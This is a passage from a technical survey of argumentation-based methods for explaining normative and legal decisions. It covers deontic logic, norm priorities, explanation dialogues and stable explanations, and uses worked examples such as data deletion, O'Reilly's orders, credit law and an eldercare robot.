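"Inapplicable" is a misleading word for the duty to process data lawfully, because the company broke this duty and was not exempt from it. The calculus uses the same formula for a broken norm and for a norm that has lost to another. The premises distinguish the two cases. Argument 2 rests only on a constraint that repeats a fact, so the duty conflicts with what has already happened, not with another duty. A program that puts the explanation into words should use this difference to report a breach.

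The verdict also depends on the constraint. Van Berkel and Straßer show that, without it, Chisholm's puzzle has three equally acceptable outcomes, one for each norm that could be dropped. In the deletion case, the outcomes are to process the data lawfully and keep it, to process it lawfully and erase it, and only to erase it. Without the constraint, the duty to erase would no longer be sceptically acceptable, so an explanation of the deletion should mention that the breach cannot be undone.

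### What the match with Input/Output logic guarantees

The main result of van Berkel and Straßer is that these arguments agree exactly with Input/Output logic, which gives them a basis outside the argumentation framework. Input/Output logic is a well-established logic of norms, developed by David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre, that takes facts as input and produces obligations as output. The version with constraints selects the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the constraints. In the deletion case there is one such set, which contains the contract's norm and the erasure rule but not the duty to process lawfully.

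The proof first shows that one can build an argument for an obligation from some facts and norms exactly when Input/Output logic derives the obligation from them. It then shows that the stable extensions correspond one to one to the largest consistent sets of norms. Each extension consists of all the arguments that one can build from the facts, the constraints and one such set. The two methods therefore accept the same obligations, both credulously and sceptically (on the weaker reading). The calculus has 16 variants, which cover all eight original systems of Input/Output logic.

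Every obligation the logic derives has an argument that gives the reasons for it, and the calculus never accepts an obligation that the logic rejects. The logic alone is less useful for explaining. It leaves a norm out of a consistent set without showing what ruled it out, and its proofs combine norms into new ones, so a proof can establish an obligation without showing the reasons for it. If the user supplies the wrong norms or facts, both methods reach the same wrong conclusions.

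In their later paper, van Berkel and Straßer show that stable and preferred extensions always coincide in this calculus. They also show that the grounded extension consists of the arguments shared by all stable extensions and takes at most two rounds to build. An argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the facts and constraints alone defeat each of its attackers. This gives an overseer a simple way to check a sceptical verdict. The duty to erase passes this check because the constraint ¬l by itself defeats the customer's objection.

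### Attacking a norm or attacking its conclusion

Researchers disagree about whether an attack should target a norm. In *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations*, Beirlaen and Straßer (2018) let arguments attack conclusions instead. In their example, a house ought to have no dog. It ought to have a warning sign if there is a dog, and no sign if there isn't. It is settled that there is a dog. This fact attacks the duty to have no dog and every argument built on it, including the argument against a sign. The duty to put up a sign therefore survives, just as the duty to erase does in the deletion case.

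The verdicts agree, but van Berkel and Straßer object that an attack on a conclusion does not identify which reason is at fault. This matters most for long arguments, since a customer who hears only "you must not keep the data" in reply to a chain of three norms doesn't learn which of the three failed.

Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, take the opposite side. In the systems they build on, an attack on a norm succeeds regardless of priorities. They consider this groundless in law, where an opponent who claims that a norm doesn't apply has to give reasons. They would replace the attack with a rival norm that has the same condition but the opposite conclusion, and is supported by a higher-ranking principle.

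They are right that such a claim needs support, but the premises of van Berkel and Straßer's arguments provide it. The replacement also goes too far in some cases. Suppose a court strikes out the contract's retention clause, and tax law separately requires the company to keep the same record. An attack on the clause doesn't affect the tax argument. But a rival norm that concludes "there is no duty to keep this record" conflicts with the tax argument too, and if its principle ranks high enough, it will defeat a duty that the court never considered.

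### When norms have ranks

The Deontic Argumentation Calculus has no priorities among norms, so it gives us no way to choose between the six-year clause and the statute. If we add a ranking that puts statutes above contracts, the duty to erase prevails, because each side's argument uses a single norm and we only have to compare those two. Comparing arguments is harder when one of them chains several norms of different rank.

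Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, study this with a puzzle about Corporal O'Reilly, who has orders from three officers. A higher number means a higher rank:

1. The Captain: in winter, turn the heating on.
2. The Major: in winter, keep the window closed.
3. The Colonel: whenever the heating is on, open the window.

It is winter. The argument for opening the window uses the Captain's order (rank 1) and then the Colonel's (rank 3). The argument for keeping the window closed uses only the Major's order (rank 2).

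The last-link principle ranks an argument by its final norm, so the argument for opening the window has rank 3 and beats the Major's order. O'Reilly must therefore turn on the heating and open the window. The weakest-link principle ranks an argument by its lowest-ranking norm, so the same argument has rank 1 and loses to the Major's order. In that case, O'Reilly must turn on the heating and keep the window closed.

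Liao and colleagues prove that, when no two norms have the same rank, these principles reproduce two older procedures for applying ranked norms. Weakest link matches Greedy, which at each step applies the highest-ranking norm whose condition is met, unless this would cause a contradiction. Last link matches Reduction, which starts from a guessed outcome, collects every norm that the outcome would trigger, and checks whether applying these norms in order of rank gives the same outcome. A third procedure, Optimization, goes through the norms from the top and keeps each one that is compatible with those already kept. Optimization keeps the Colonel's order and the Major's, and drops the Captain's because adding it would produce a contradiction. To reproduce this with arguments, Liao and colleagues have to add defeats against any argument that uses a dropped norm.

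| Method | What O'Reilly must do | Whose order goes unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Last link (Reduction) | Turn the heating on and open the window | The Major's |
| Weakest link (Greedy) | Turn the heating on and keep the window closed | The Colonel's |
| Optimization | Keep the window closed | The Captain's |

Without the ranks, van Berkel and Straßer's calculus would have three stable extensions here, one for each order that O'Reilly could drop, and each method selects a different one. Not every approach allows all three. Van Berkel and Straßer note that ASPIC+, a widely used system for building arguments from rules, would normally accept the first step of such a chain, since nothing directly contradicts "turn the heating on". Their own calculus also allows arguments against the first step based on what it leads to.

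The choice of principle changes the explanation as well as the verdict. Under last link, O'Reilly should open the window because the Colonel ordered it and outranks the Major. Under weakest link, O'Reilly should keep it closed because the Major ordered it, and the case for opening it depends on an order from the Captain, whom the Major outranks. Both explanations are based on real orders and ranks, and neither would seem wrong to a reader, but both leave out the principle that determined the verdict.

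The same thing can happen to a record-keeping agent. Suppose a team leader tells it to archive every new record, a department head tells it not to keep this one, and the data-protection officer requires it to keep whatever is in the archive. As in the puzzle, the ranks differ: the officer outranks the department head, who outranks the team leader. The agent keeps the record under last link and deletes it under weakest link. If it deletes the record and explains only that "the department head outranks the team leader", an overseer can't tell that last link would have reversed the decision, so the explanation has to name the principle too.

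Researchers disagree about which principle is right. Beirlaen and Straßer use weakest link in their treatment of priorities, while Yu and Lu consider last link more reasonable for norms, and Rotolo and Sartor also use it. In O'Reilly's case, last link has the advantage of comparing the two orders that actually conflict, both about the window. Weakest link treats a chain of reasons as no better than its weakest reason, but here it leads O'Reilly to disobey the most senior officer. A strict ranking doesn't always give a single answer either. In another example from Liao and colleagues, Reduction returns two incompatible sets of obligations although no two norms share a rank.

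The ranking of norms may itself need to be justified. According to Rotolo and Sartor, a decision between two applicable legal rules has to include a preference for one of them, and possibly reasons for that preference. Legal systems provide some of these reasons, such as the principles that a constitution outranks ordinary legislation and that a later law overrides an earlier one. A company's internal policies often have no such principles, in which case the priority is whatever someone entered.

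### Extracting an explanation

Once a program has worked out which arguments stand, it still has to select what to tell the person who asked. Yu and Lu define this selection for LeSAC, a system that helps designers of autonomous vehicles to check and defend their designs in law. Each norm in LeSAC rests on a legal or ethical principle, and the principles have a ranking. The explanation of a conclusion consists of:

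- the norms in an accepted argument for the conclusion, and the principles behind its last norms,
- the same for an accepted argument that defends it, which may be the argument itself, and
- any ranking among the principles already listed.

In one LeSAC example, a car carrying a passenger meets a dog in the road. Braking hard would endanger the passenger. The car can swerve into a tree, which damages the car, or into a street lamp, which damages the lamp. Under LeSAC, the car should hit the tree. The explanation lists the norms about keeping passengers safe, not hurting the dog and swerving. It also lists the principles that citizens' lives come first and that an animal's life is worth more than property, and ranks the first principle above the second.

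This explains well why the car neither braked nor hit the dog, but not why it hit the tree and spared the lamp, since both are property. The manufacturer's preference for damaging its own car over damaging public property settled that. LeSAC stores this preference separately from the norms and principles, so the definition does not cover it. Yu and Lu do mention the preference when they put the explanation into words. They add that the designer need not give a more detailed account, but a regulator might well want one.

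Explanations under this definition also omit the losing norm. In another of their cases, the only passenger in an autonomous car must stay sober, because the law treats this passenger as the driver. A conflicting norm, that passengers need not stay sober, loses because its principle ranks lower. The explanation includes neither that norm nor its rank. For the six-year clause, a LeSAC explanation of the deletion would likewise include the erasure rule and its principle but not the contract.

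A dispute tree shows the losing side's arguments as well as the winning side's. It is a debate between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent opens with an argument, the opponent replies with every argument that attacks it, and the proponent may answer each reply with one attack. If the proponent can answer every attack without using any of the opponent's arguments, the opening argument stands.

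In *An Argumentative Approach for Explaining Preemption in Soft-Constraint Based Norms*, Fungwacharakorn, Tsushima and colleagues (2024) use these trees to explain pre-emption, where a higher norm overrides a lower one as more information comes in. They rank the norms and allow the lower ones to give way. An argument consists of some of the facts, the best set of norms consistent with those facts, and what this set implies about the action. One argument attacks another if it includes more of the facts and reaches a different result, and no argument with fewer facts already reaches that result.

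In the overtaking example, drivers should generally not overtake. If the car ahead appears to be obstructed they should overtake, but if it is in a danger zone they should not. When both conditions hold, the tree is a short exchange in which the proponent cites the general rule, the opponent points to the obstruction, and the proponent replies with the danger zone. For a customer record, the corresponding steps might be that the company generally keeps records, that it had no legal ground for processing this one, and that a court has ordered it to preserve the record as evidence. This is easy to follow, but it reads too much like a story, because the steps go from fewer facts to more, which may not be the order in which the agent learned them.

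Fungwacharakorn and colleagues prove that every obligation or prohibition has such an explanation if higher norms take strict precedence over lower ones and every largest consistent combination of norms and facts settles whether to do the action. A serious limitation is that an explanation can also exist for an obligation or prohibition that doesn't hold. If two norms of equal rank conflict, one tree explains why the action is obligatory and another explains why it is forbidden, although it is neither. A program must therefore establish that the obligation holds before it presents a tree, and an overseer can't treat the tree as evidence that it does. The method also can't yet explain why something is not obligatory, because the cause might be a deliberate permission or an unresolved conflict.

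### Justifying an argument and explaining a conclusion

Rotolo and Sartor argue that explaining a legal decision and justifying it can have the same structure but differ in purpose. Both present reasons that support the decision and prevail over the reasons against it. Somebody who justifies a decision endorses those reasons, while somebody who gives what they call a rational explanation reconstructs the reasons of its supporters and may think the decision wrong. Their example is *Dobbs*, the 2022 ruling in which the US Supreme Court held that there is no constitutional right to abortion. An opponent of the ruling can set out the majority's reasoning about constitutional interpretation and the powers of the states, and still hold that there are stronger reasons against it. Both activities differ from causal explanation, which would cite the judges' politics or religious convictions.

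An overseer reviewing the deletion is in the opponent's position. The overseer needs to see how the deletion follows from the agent's norms, facts and priorities, but doesn't have to agree with any of them. The explanation also shows how the agent made its decision only if the agent reasons from explicit rules. Rotolo and Sartor note that with an opaque machine-learning system, somebody has to construct the arguments separately, to imitate a decision the system reached in some other way.

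They also distinguish between showing that an argument stands and explaining why a conclusion holds, because several arguments can support one conclusion. Suppose the company must erase the record for two reasons: it processed the data unlawfully, and the customer has asked for erasure under a separate rule. Rotolo and Sartor define several kinds of explanation, which now come apart:

- An explanation by sufficient arguments is a smallest set of arguments that supports the conclusion and defeats every objection. Either reason will do.
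- An explanation by necessary arguments is a smallest set whose removal would leave the conclusion without support. It has to contain something from both lines of argument.
- A contrastive explanation is a smallest change to the facts, rules or priorities after which the conclusion no longer holds. For the facts, the processing would have to be lawful and the request absent.

If an overseer asks whether valid consent would have kept the record from being erased, the answer is therefore "no", even though the unlawful processing is a sufficient explanation of the duty to erase it.

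Contrastive explanations can also recover what LeSAC leaves out. In the six-year case, with the statute ranked above the contract, the sufficient explanation omits the contract because, in Rotolo and Sartor's system, an argument that loses on priority never counts as defeating the other side. But if we delete the priority, neither duty is sceptically acceptable. The priority of the statute over the contract is therefore a contrastive explanation of the duty to erase, and the one the customer needs. Rotolo and Sartor illustrate contrastive explanation with pandemic rules that make a lockdown obligatory. One explanation of the lockdown is that people are not wearing masks. If they were, the infection would not spread, the hospitals would not collapse and the duty to lock down would not arise.

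### Does a large graph explain anything?

A framework with many arguments can be harder to understand than the decision it should explain. In an example from Beirlaen and Straßer, three ranked norms conflict because any two can be fulfilled together but not all three. A person could explain the result in one sentence by saying that the lowest-ranking norm gives way, but Beirlaen and Straßer need 14 arguments to derive it. The seven arguments in the table for the deletion are only a selection from an infinite framework. The framework is infinite because the calculus includes ordinary logic and therefore generates an argument for every logical consequence of a duty, such as the duty to erase the data or publish them.

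The usual reply is that nobody has to look at the whole framework. Rotolo and Sartor extract explanations from the framework rather than treating it as the explanation. Van Berkel and Straßer use Fan and Toni's notion of related admissibility for the same purpose. One chooses an argument as the topic and looks for an admissible set whose members all help to defend it. In the weapon dilemma, if the topic is Smith's duty to prevent the crime, two arguments are enough. One establishes the duty. The other defeats the only counterargument by showing that the duty to return the weapon is inapplicable, since Smith can't do both.

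In the deletion case, the set containing arguments 1 and 2 meets this definition. Combined with argument 5, the one objection that must be answered, it gives roughly this explanation: "The company must erase the data because it processed them unlawfully. You may object that it ought to have processed them lawfully and would then have had to keep them, but it is too late for that." The explanation mentions the contract because the contract's norm is a premise of the objection. Other methods reduce the material just as much. In the overtaking example, eight ways of keeping or dropping the three norms and four possible states of knowledge make 32 combinations. Only four of these count as arguments, and three of those appear in the tree.

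The reply therefore meets the complaint about size, at least for small examples like these. Larger collections of norms can take a long time to process, because finding the best consistent set of ranked norms is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

Relevance alone also doesn't determine which explanation to give. Arguments 1 and 7 form another, equally small related admissible set for the duty to erase. Argument 7 counters the customer's objection. Its premises are the contract's norm and the erasure rule, and its conclusion is that the duty to process lawfully is the one to drop. The same argument could be made without the constraint that the breach can no longer be repaired, but the customer's position would then be exactly as defensible as the company's. A program that selected this pair would give the customer a short, relevant explanation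 with no false premises, but it would leave out the reason the company's side wins.

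## How does an explanation answer an objection or survive a new fact?

A customer who knows about the contract will probably ask why the company must erase the record despite its duty to keep it, rather than just why it must erase it. Van Berkel and Straßer start every explanation from a question of this form because norms often conflict. They model the answer as a dialogue in which both sides must prove something.

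### The dialogue and its burdens of proof

The dialogue takes place between an explainer, here the record-keeping agent, and somebody who wants an explanation, here the customer. It always begins with the same four moves. The agent states that the company must erase the record. The customer asks why, despite the duty to keep it. The agent gives an argument for erasing, and then asks the customer to support the supposed duty to keep. From then on, both sides put forward arguments built from the same norms, facts and constraints. The dialogue succeeds if four conditions hold:

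1. The agent has an argument for erasing the record and can answer every objection to it.
2. The customer has an argument for keeping the record, and it is incompatible with the agent's argument.
3. The agent can defeat the customer's argument and answer every objection to this reply.
4. The agent's defence of erasing is compatible with its case against keeping.

The agent has the burden of proof for conditions 1 and 3, and the customer has it for conditions 2 and 4. The agent's position therefore counts as coherent unless the customer shows that it isn't.

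In the deletion case, the agent argues that the company processed the data unlawfully and must erase any data it has processed unlawfully. The customer objects that the company ought to process data lawfully and keep lawfully processed data, so the erasure rule must be set aside. The agent replies that the processing has already happened, so the duty to process this data lawfully can no longer guide the company. The customer cannot answer this, because the reply relies on a settled fact and uses no norm that the customer could attack.

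The customer still has to support the duty to keep the record, and does so with the same two norms used in the objection. The customer also shows that this argument is incompatible with the agent's, since their combined premises would require the company to both erase the record and keep it. The agent defeats the argument for keeping the record by pointing out again that the breach has already happened. The customer can find no conflict among the agent's own arguments, so the dialogue is successful.

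If the agent had instead claimed that the company must keep the record, the same arguments would have been available with the roles reversed. The customer could have used the breach to defeat the agent's claim and defend the duty to erase, so the dialogue would have been unsuccessful.

A dialogue is semi-successful if the agent can defend its claim but the customer can't establish a conflict. Suppose the customer asks why the company must erase the record despite its duty to log the decision. The company can do both, so the agent has no conflicting argument to defeat. Van Berkel and Straßer think a good explainer should show that the duties are compatible, and that the customer should then be able to withdraw or replace the question. Their protocol doesn't yet provide for either.

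Under condition 4, an agent can't pick whichever reply is convenient. Suppose the agent is defending the duty to erase the record, and the objection is that the contract requires the company to keep it on its own servers. The agent can't reply that a company policy requires moving the record to an outside archive, because the company can't both erase the record and archive it.

### What counts as winning

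The protocol has two versions, which differ in who may repeat an argument. When nothing ranks the six-year clause against the statute, the agent argues for erasing, the customer replies that the contract makes the erasure rule inapplicable, and the agent replies that the erasure rule makes the contract's clause inapplicable. In the credulous version, the customer may not repeat an argument within the same line of debate, so the customer has no reply left and the dialogue succeeds. In the sceptical version, the agent may not repeat an argument but the customer may, so the customer can use the same objection again and the agent has no reply left.

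An agent that had kept the record would also have won the credulous version, so winning it shows only that the agent's position is defensible. An overseer who wants to know whether the company had to erase the record should insist on the sceptical version.

The sceptical version also shows which replies are weak. In the original deletion case, the agent could try to answer the customer from the contract's norm and the erasure rule, without mentioning the breach. But the customer's objection attacks this reply too, so the agent then has to mention the breach, which it could have done at once. The agent never needs a long chain of replies, because the facts and constraints alone can defend any sceptical verdict.

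### What the listener knows

The customer in this model states the whole question, but many people would ask only why the company deleted their record. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, point out that people rarely state the alternative they have in mind, so the listener has to infer it. They had participants read short stories and judge which alternative the person asking "why?" meant. The participants also judged what they would have expected to happen, what was most similar to what did happen, and what could have happened instead. The unstated alternative to deleting the record might be keeping it, asking the customer first, or deleting only part of it, and each of these needs a different answer.

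Both sides of the dialogue also draw on the same norms and facts. In practice, a customer may not know that the company had no consent on file, and the agent may not know about a promise a salesperson made. Van Berkel and Straßer therefore want explainers to ask questions, keep track of what each side has accepted, and have some model of what the other person believes. *Tailoring explanations through conversation* (Luo, Studer and Dastani, 2025) proposes a similar method, in which the explainer learns about the other person's background from the conversation and adapts the explanation to it.

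Some questions don't fit the dialogue model. The answer to Van Berkel and Straßer's own question about overtaking on the left is a permission, but their model contains only obligations, none of which outranks another. Permissions are also hard to add. Suppose a company's duty to erase a record has defeated its duty to keep it, and a permission to retain evidence then defeats the duty to erase. The company may now keep the record, but its duty to keep it does not generally return.

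### Naming the fact that makes the difference

Ciabattoni and colleagues have a definition that does cover permissions. It answers a contrastive question with a pair of facts and needs no dialogue. Fact C rather than fact D explains why someone must do A, when they might have been allowed to do B, if:

1. C is true, and the obligation to do A detaches from it.
2. A and B can't both happen.
3. Given D, doing B is permitted, and either the knowledge base doesn't establish D or C entails D.

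Exchanging obligation and permission gives the definition for the reverse question, why someone may do A when they might have had to do B.

Their example comes from Austrian motor-vehicle law, which forbids driving a vehicle longer than 12 metres unless the excess is at most 500 mm and is due to aerodynamic devices. Suppose we know only that a lorry is over 12 metres long. The driver is forbidden to take it on the road because it is over 12 metres long, rather than over that length by at most 500 mm due to such a device. Condition 3 holds because nothing establishes that the exception applies.

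Now suppose the lorry is 12.3 metres long and the extra 30 cm come from an aerodynamic device. The driver may drive it because the device accounts for a small excess, rather than because the lorry is over 12 metres long. Both facts are true this time, but the first entails the second, so condition 3 holds again. The earlier explanation of the ban fails condition 3 for this lorry, because the exception is now an established fact and being over 12 metres long doesn't entail it.

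Under the definition, the explanation for the deletion is that the company must erase the record because the processing was unlawful rather than lawful. This is much shorter than the dialogue and, like counterfactual explanations of machine-learning models, indicates what would have had to be different. However, it does not address the customer's reasoning. Suppose a customer thinks that the company ought to have processed the data lawfully and therefore ought to keep the data. The customer will learn that the processing was unlawful, but not why this defeats the argument.

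The pair of facts also only partly identifies the kind of conflict. If the second fact is false, its norm was never triggered, and if it is true, a more specific norm overrode that norm. The second fact is false for both the lorry without a device and the unlawfully processed record, although the company has broken a duty and the lorry's owner may have done nothing wrong. As with deliberative obligations, recognising the breach requires a separate check for a violated norm.

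The definition is suitably cautious when a conflict is unresolved. In the six-year case, the explanation that the company must erase the record because the processing was unlawful, rather than because the record is only two years old, fails condition 3. The record's age is an established fact, and unlawful processing doesn't entail it. Under the credulous dialogue, the agent would have won.

But the definition can also explain a ban that doesn't apply. Nothing in the two rules about long vehicles says that shorter ones may drive, so Ciabattoni and colleagues add a permission for vehicles of up to 12 metres. Consider the 12.3-metre lorry with the device again. "Over 12 metres rather than at most 12 metres" now meets all three conditions as an explanation of why the driver may not drive. The general ban still detaches from the lorry's length, and condition 3 compares it only with the permission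 for shorter vehicles, not with the exception. A program should therefore first work out what the driver ought to do, all things considered, and only then look for a contrast. (The definition leaves out contrasts between two permissions, because someone may have permission to do either of two incompatible things.)

### Explanations that new facts can't overturn

Someone who knew only that the lorry was over 12 metres long could correctly explain why the driver had to leave it parked, but the explanation would no longer hold once somebody measured the aerodynamic device. Ciabattoni and colleagues explain conclusions from a fixed set of norms and facts, so they are not mainly concerned with this kind of change. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues address it directly in *Inference to the Stable Explanations* (2022), where they call an explanation stable if the same conclusion follows whatever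 evidence turns up later. Their *Stable Normative Explanations* (2022) extends the idea to obligations and permissions.

The problem is familiar from litigation, where each party wants to present facts that the other side can't undermine by adding more facts. Governatori and colleagues also give an example from Australian law, which in some circumstances permits people to withhold information about an old, "spent" conviction. The permission doesn't apply if the information goes to certain bodies that vet people who work with children. Whether a body falls under this exclusion depends on whether another law requires or permits it to collect such information. The explanation "you may withhold it because the conviction is spent" may therefore be correct but fail once we learn who is asking.

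Their definition uses defeasible deontic logic, which has facts, rules and a ranking of rules. An obligation follows if some applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it loses to a higher-ranking rule on the obligation's side. Permissions work in much the same way. The definition of stability then has three steps:

- A fact is admissible if no rule has it, or its opposite, as a conclusion. If a rule defines insolvency, for instance, one can't simply enter that somebody is insolvent, but has to enter the facts that make them so. Obligations and permissions from outside the rules can also be admissible facts.
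- A normative case for a conclusion is a consistent set of admissible facts from which the conclusion follows.
- The case is stable if the conclusion still follows after the addition of any further admissible facts that are consistent with it.

Governatori and colleagues illustrate this with rules about credit. The law forbids credit activities in general, but an employee may carry them out on behalf of an employer who has a credit licence. This permission outranks the general prohibition. A further rule forbids credit activities to anyone the law requires to be banned, and this rule outranks the employee's permission. The law requires insolvent people to be banned, and anyone who fails to make a required payment counts as insolvent.

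Suppose the only known facts are that Dana acts on behalf of an employer and that the employer has a licence. Dana is then permitted to carry out credit activities, and these two facts correctly explain why. But the explanation is unstable. If it turns out that Dana had to make a payment and didn't, Dana is insolvent, the law requires a ban, and credit activities are forbidden. Adding the fact that Dana has made the payment would make the explanation stable, because it would rule out the missed payment that leads to a ban.

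A weaker property, deontic stability, requires only that the conclusion survive new obligations and permissions. Dana's original explanation has this property. A new duty to make a payment does not by itself overturn the conclusion, since Dana becomes insolvent only by failing to pay.

Stability depends heavily on how the rules are ranked. Governatori and colleagues describe holding a credit licence as a stable explanation of the permission. This would require the licence rule to outrank the ban for insolvent people, but the ranking they list doesn't include that. Both rules therefore apply to an insolvent licence holder and neither outranks the other, so the logic establishes neither the permission nor the prohibition. The case is then not stable, but it isn't unstable by their definition either, because that requires new facts that establish the opposite conclusion. Such mistakes are easy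 to make by hand, which is a good reason to check stability with a program.

### What stability adds to the deletion

With only the three data-protection norms, the unlawful processing is a stable explanation of the duty to erase the record. That explanation becomes unstable if we add a rule that a court order to preserve the record takes precedence. A stable explanation would then have to include both that the company had no legal ground for the processing and that no court had ordered it to preserve the record. Each further exception may require the explanation to include the absence of something else.

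A stable explanation can thus be much longer than a minimal one, and most of the extra material would not interest the customer. It would be more useful to an overseer, who could use it as a checklist before an irreversible deletion. But if the programmers left out the exception for court orders, the short explanation will wrongly appear stable.

The facts in a stable case also need not be true. Governatori and colleagues describe their original notion as a restricted form of abduction, which reasons backwards from a conclusion to facts that would account for it. This suits one of their examples, a business that wants to know in advance what it must do to serve alcohol legally. They also define an optimal stable explanation, which is intended to be the one that best complies with the obligations in force. An explanation of a deletion that has already happened must use only facts that actually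 held, however badly the company complied.

### Stable arguments

*Stable Normative Explanations* (Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the idea in formal argumentation. Here, an explanation is a smallest set of arguments that contains an accepted argument for the conclusion and any arguments needed to defend it. The explanation is stable if it remains an explanation when additional facts make more arguments available.

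In their simpler version of the credit example, the ban for insolvent people outranks the licence. If somebody has a licence and is insolvent, the argument from insolvency to a ban to a prohibition defeats the argument from the licence. This explanation is stable because no rule outranks the ban. If nobody knew about the insolvency, the argument from the licence would explain a permission, but that explanation is not stable.

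The two definitions can disagree about whether an explanation is stable. Suppose a new fact triggers one rule that defeats the original reason for erasing the record, and a still stronger rule that requires erasing it. The duty to erase remains, so the original facts may still count as a stable case in the logic. In the argumentation version the explanation is not stable, because its argument is defeated and a different one now supports the conclusion. This stricter version seems better for explaining, because under the looser one, an explanation could count as stable even though the reason it gave the customer no longer holds.

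### The cost of checking

In defeasible deontic logic, working out what follows from a given set of facts is fast, taking time polynomial in the size of the rules and facts. Checking whether a conclusion is stable is much harder because it concerns every possible addition to those facts. Each open fact can turn out true, turn out false or remain unknown, so 20 independent open facts allow about 3.5 billion combinations. Adding all the unfavourable facts at once can miss a change in the conclusion, because exceptions can have exceptions. For example, a court order may defeat the duty to erase, but adding both the order and its later withdrawal leaves the duty intact.

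Governatori and colleagues prove that deciding whether a case is stable is co-NP-complete and that deciding whether it is unstable is NP-complete. Di Florio and colleagues extend these results to their version. Given facts that overturn the conclusion, one can quickly demonstrate instability by adding them and running the logic again. No known way of demonstrating stability is short in every case.

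Governatori and colleagues conclude that, without additional heuristics, it is not generally feasible for a program to question a user until it has settled their legal status. But these are worst-case results, and anyone can check the credit example by hand. Before an agent deletes something, it is worth searching for facts that would overturn the explanation, even if the search is incomplete. If the search finds a possible court order, for example, someone can check whether the order exists. If the search finds no such fact before time runs out, the agent should report that and not call the explanation stable.

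### Explaining a duty from earlier cases

All these methods start from written norms, but lawyers and medical ethicists often argue from earlier cases. Van Berkel and Straßer think explanations of conclusions drawn from cases need a different conceptual basis, since they involve matters such as balancing reasons.

Horty's account of precedent relies on factors that favour one outcome or the other. Suppose a regulator once ordered a company to erase a record because the company had no consent, even though it needed the record for its accounts. The same facts hold in a new case, but the customer has also asked for erasure. The reasons for erasing are at least as strong as before and the reasons against are no stronger, so a decision to keep the record would be inconsistent with the precedent. If the new record is also evidence in a lawsuit, which the earlier record was not, the precedent no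 longer forces a decision.

In *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning*, Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2026) object that some formal work on precedent connects the features of a case directly to its outcome and leaves out the obligations in between. They use defeasible deontic logic to reconstruct the reasoning inside each case, including who owes a duty to whom. The ground of a decision is a minimal set of reasoning steps that leads from the facts to the outcome and deals with any conflicts. A second layer of the logic combines precedents to decide new cases and explain the decisions. This layer also works when the precedents are incomplete or contradictory, as real ones often are.

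Redondi (2026) argues in *Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics* that precedents have a weaker role in ethics than in most formal models of law, supporting defeasible arguments without strictly determining the result. Redondi's model generates presumptive arguments from precedents and uses Dung's methods to decide which to accept. On this approach, the regulator's earlier order would still provide an argument for erasing the record that is evidence in a lawsuit, but an argument based on the lawsuit could defeat it. A customer who asked why the company kept the record despite the order could then learn which difference between the cases mattered.

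## How does an agent that decides by ethical principles explain its choice?

The methods described so far explain what someone must or may do. Explaining why an agent acted also means describing how it reached its decision, which is easiest when the agent decides by the same norms that the explanation cites. In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, Liao, Anderson and Anderson study such an agent, a robot that looks after an elderly person. The robot uses an ethical principle to rank its possible actions, then carries out the highest-ranked one.

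### Scoring and ranking the actions

The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medication, engage a patient who hasn't moved for a while, warn the patient that it will notify a human supervisor, notify the supervisor, or go and wait for a new task. It first reduces its sensor data to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery" and "refused medication". A decision tree built from an ethicist's examples then scores each action on seven duties. A score of 1 means that the action satisfies the duty to some extent, and 2 means that it satisfies it strongly. A score of −1 or −2 means that the action violates the duty, and 0 means that it does neither.

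In the paper's main example, it is time for the patient's medication, the robot has given a reminder, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. Five of the duties make a difference:

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
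| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

(Every action scores 0 on the other two duties, which are to keep the patient in contact with others and to prevent long periods of immobility.)

The robot compares actions in pairs rather than adding up their scores, which would leave warning, seeking a task and charging tied at −1. It uses a principle with ten clauses, each of which sets a minimum difference in score for every duty. A clause ranks one action above another if, for every duty, the first action's score minus the second's meets the clause's minimum.

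Clause 7, for example, requires the first action to be better by at least 1 on harm and no worse on immobility, but allows it to be worse by up to 1 on commitments and up to 2 on doing good. The minimum for each of the other three duties is −4, the lowest possible difference, so those duties can't affect the result. Warning is better than charging by 2 on harm and equal to it on immobility, commitments and doing good. Clause 7 therefore ranks warning above charging, although warning is worse for the patient's autonomy and the robot's readiness.

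The same clause ranks warning above seeking a task, but only narrowly, because warning scores 2 lower on doing good. If seeking a task had scored 2 on that duty instead of 1, no clause would have ranked either action above the other. Clause 5 ranks warning above notifying, which has the same scores except for a greater violation of autonomy. The table lists the actions in their final order, with warning first, so the robot warns the patient.

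The principle comes from cases in which ethicists agreed on the relevant duties, on how far each of two actions satisfied or violated them, and on which action was preferable. A program called GenEth learned the clauses from these cases by inductive logic programming, which finds logical rules that fit positive and negative examples. It starts with every minimum at its lowest possible value, so that any action would count as preferable to any other. It then raises some of the minimums until no clause contradicts any of the ethicists' judgments and at least one clause supports each judgment. The finished principle also ranks actions in new cases.

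### From the ranking to an explanation

Liao, Anderson and Anderson reconstruct the decision as a set of arguments, because sorting the actions doesn't by itself show which duties and clauses determined the order. One kind of argument starts from the assumption that an action's scores are acceptable, and its conclusion is that the robot should do that action. They build these arguments only for actions that satisfy at least one duty, which leaves out engaging and reminding. The other kind uses a clause, such as clause 7. If clause 7 holds and the scores for warning are acceptable, then the scores for charging are not. This argument attacks every argument that relies on the scores for charging being acceptable.

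The example has four arguments for actions and six that use clauses. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so it is accepted under every standard way of choosing extensions, as are three arguments that warning rules out charging, notifying and seeking a task. An accepted action is explained by showing that its argument has no attackers or that accepted arguments defeat every attacker. A rejected action is explained by an accepted argument against it.

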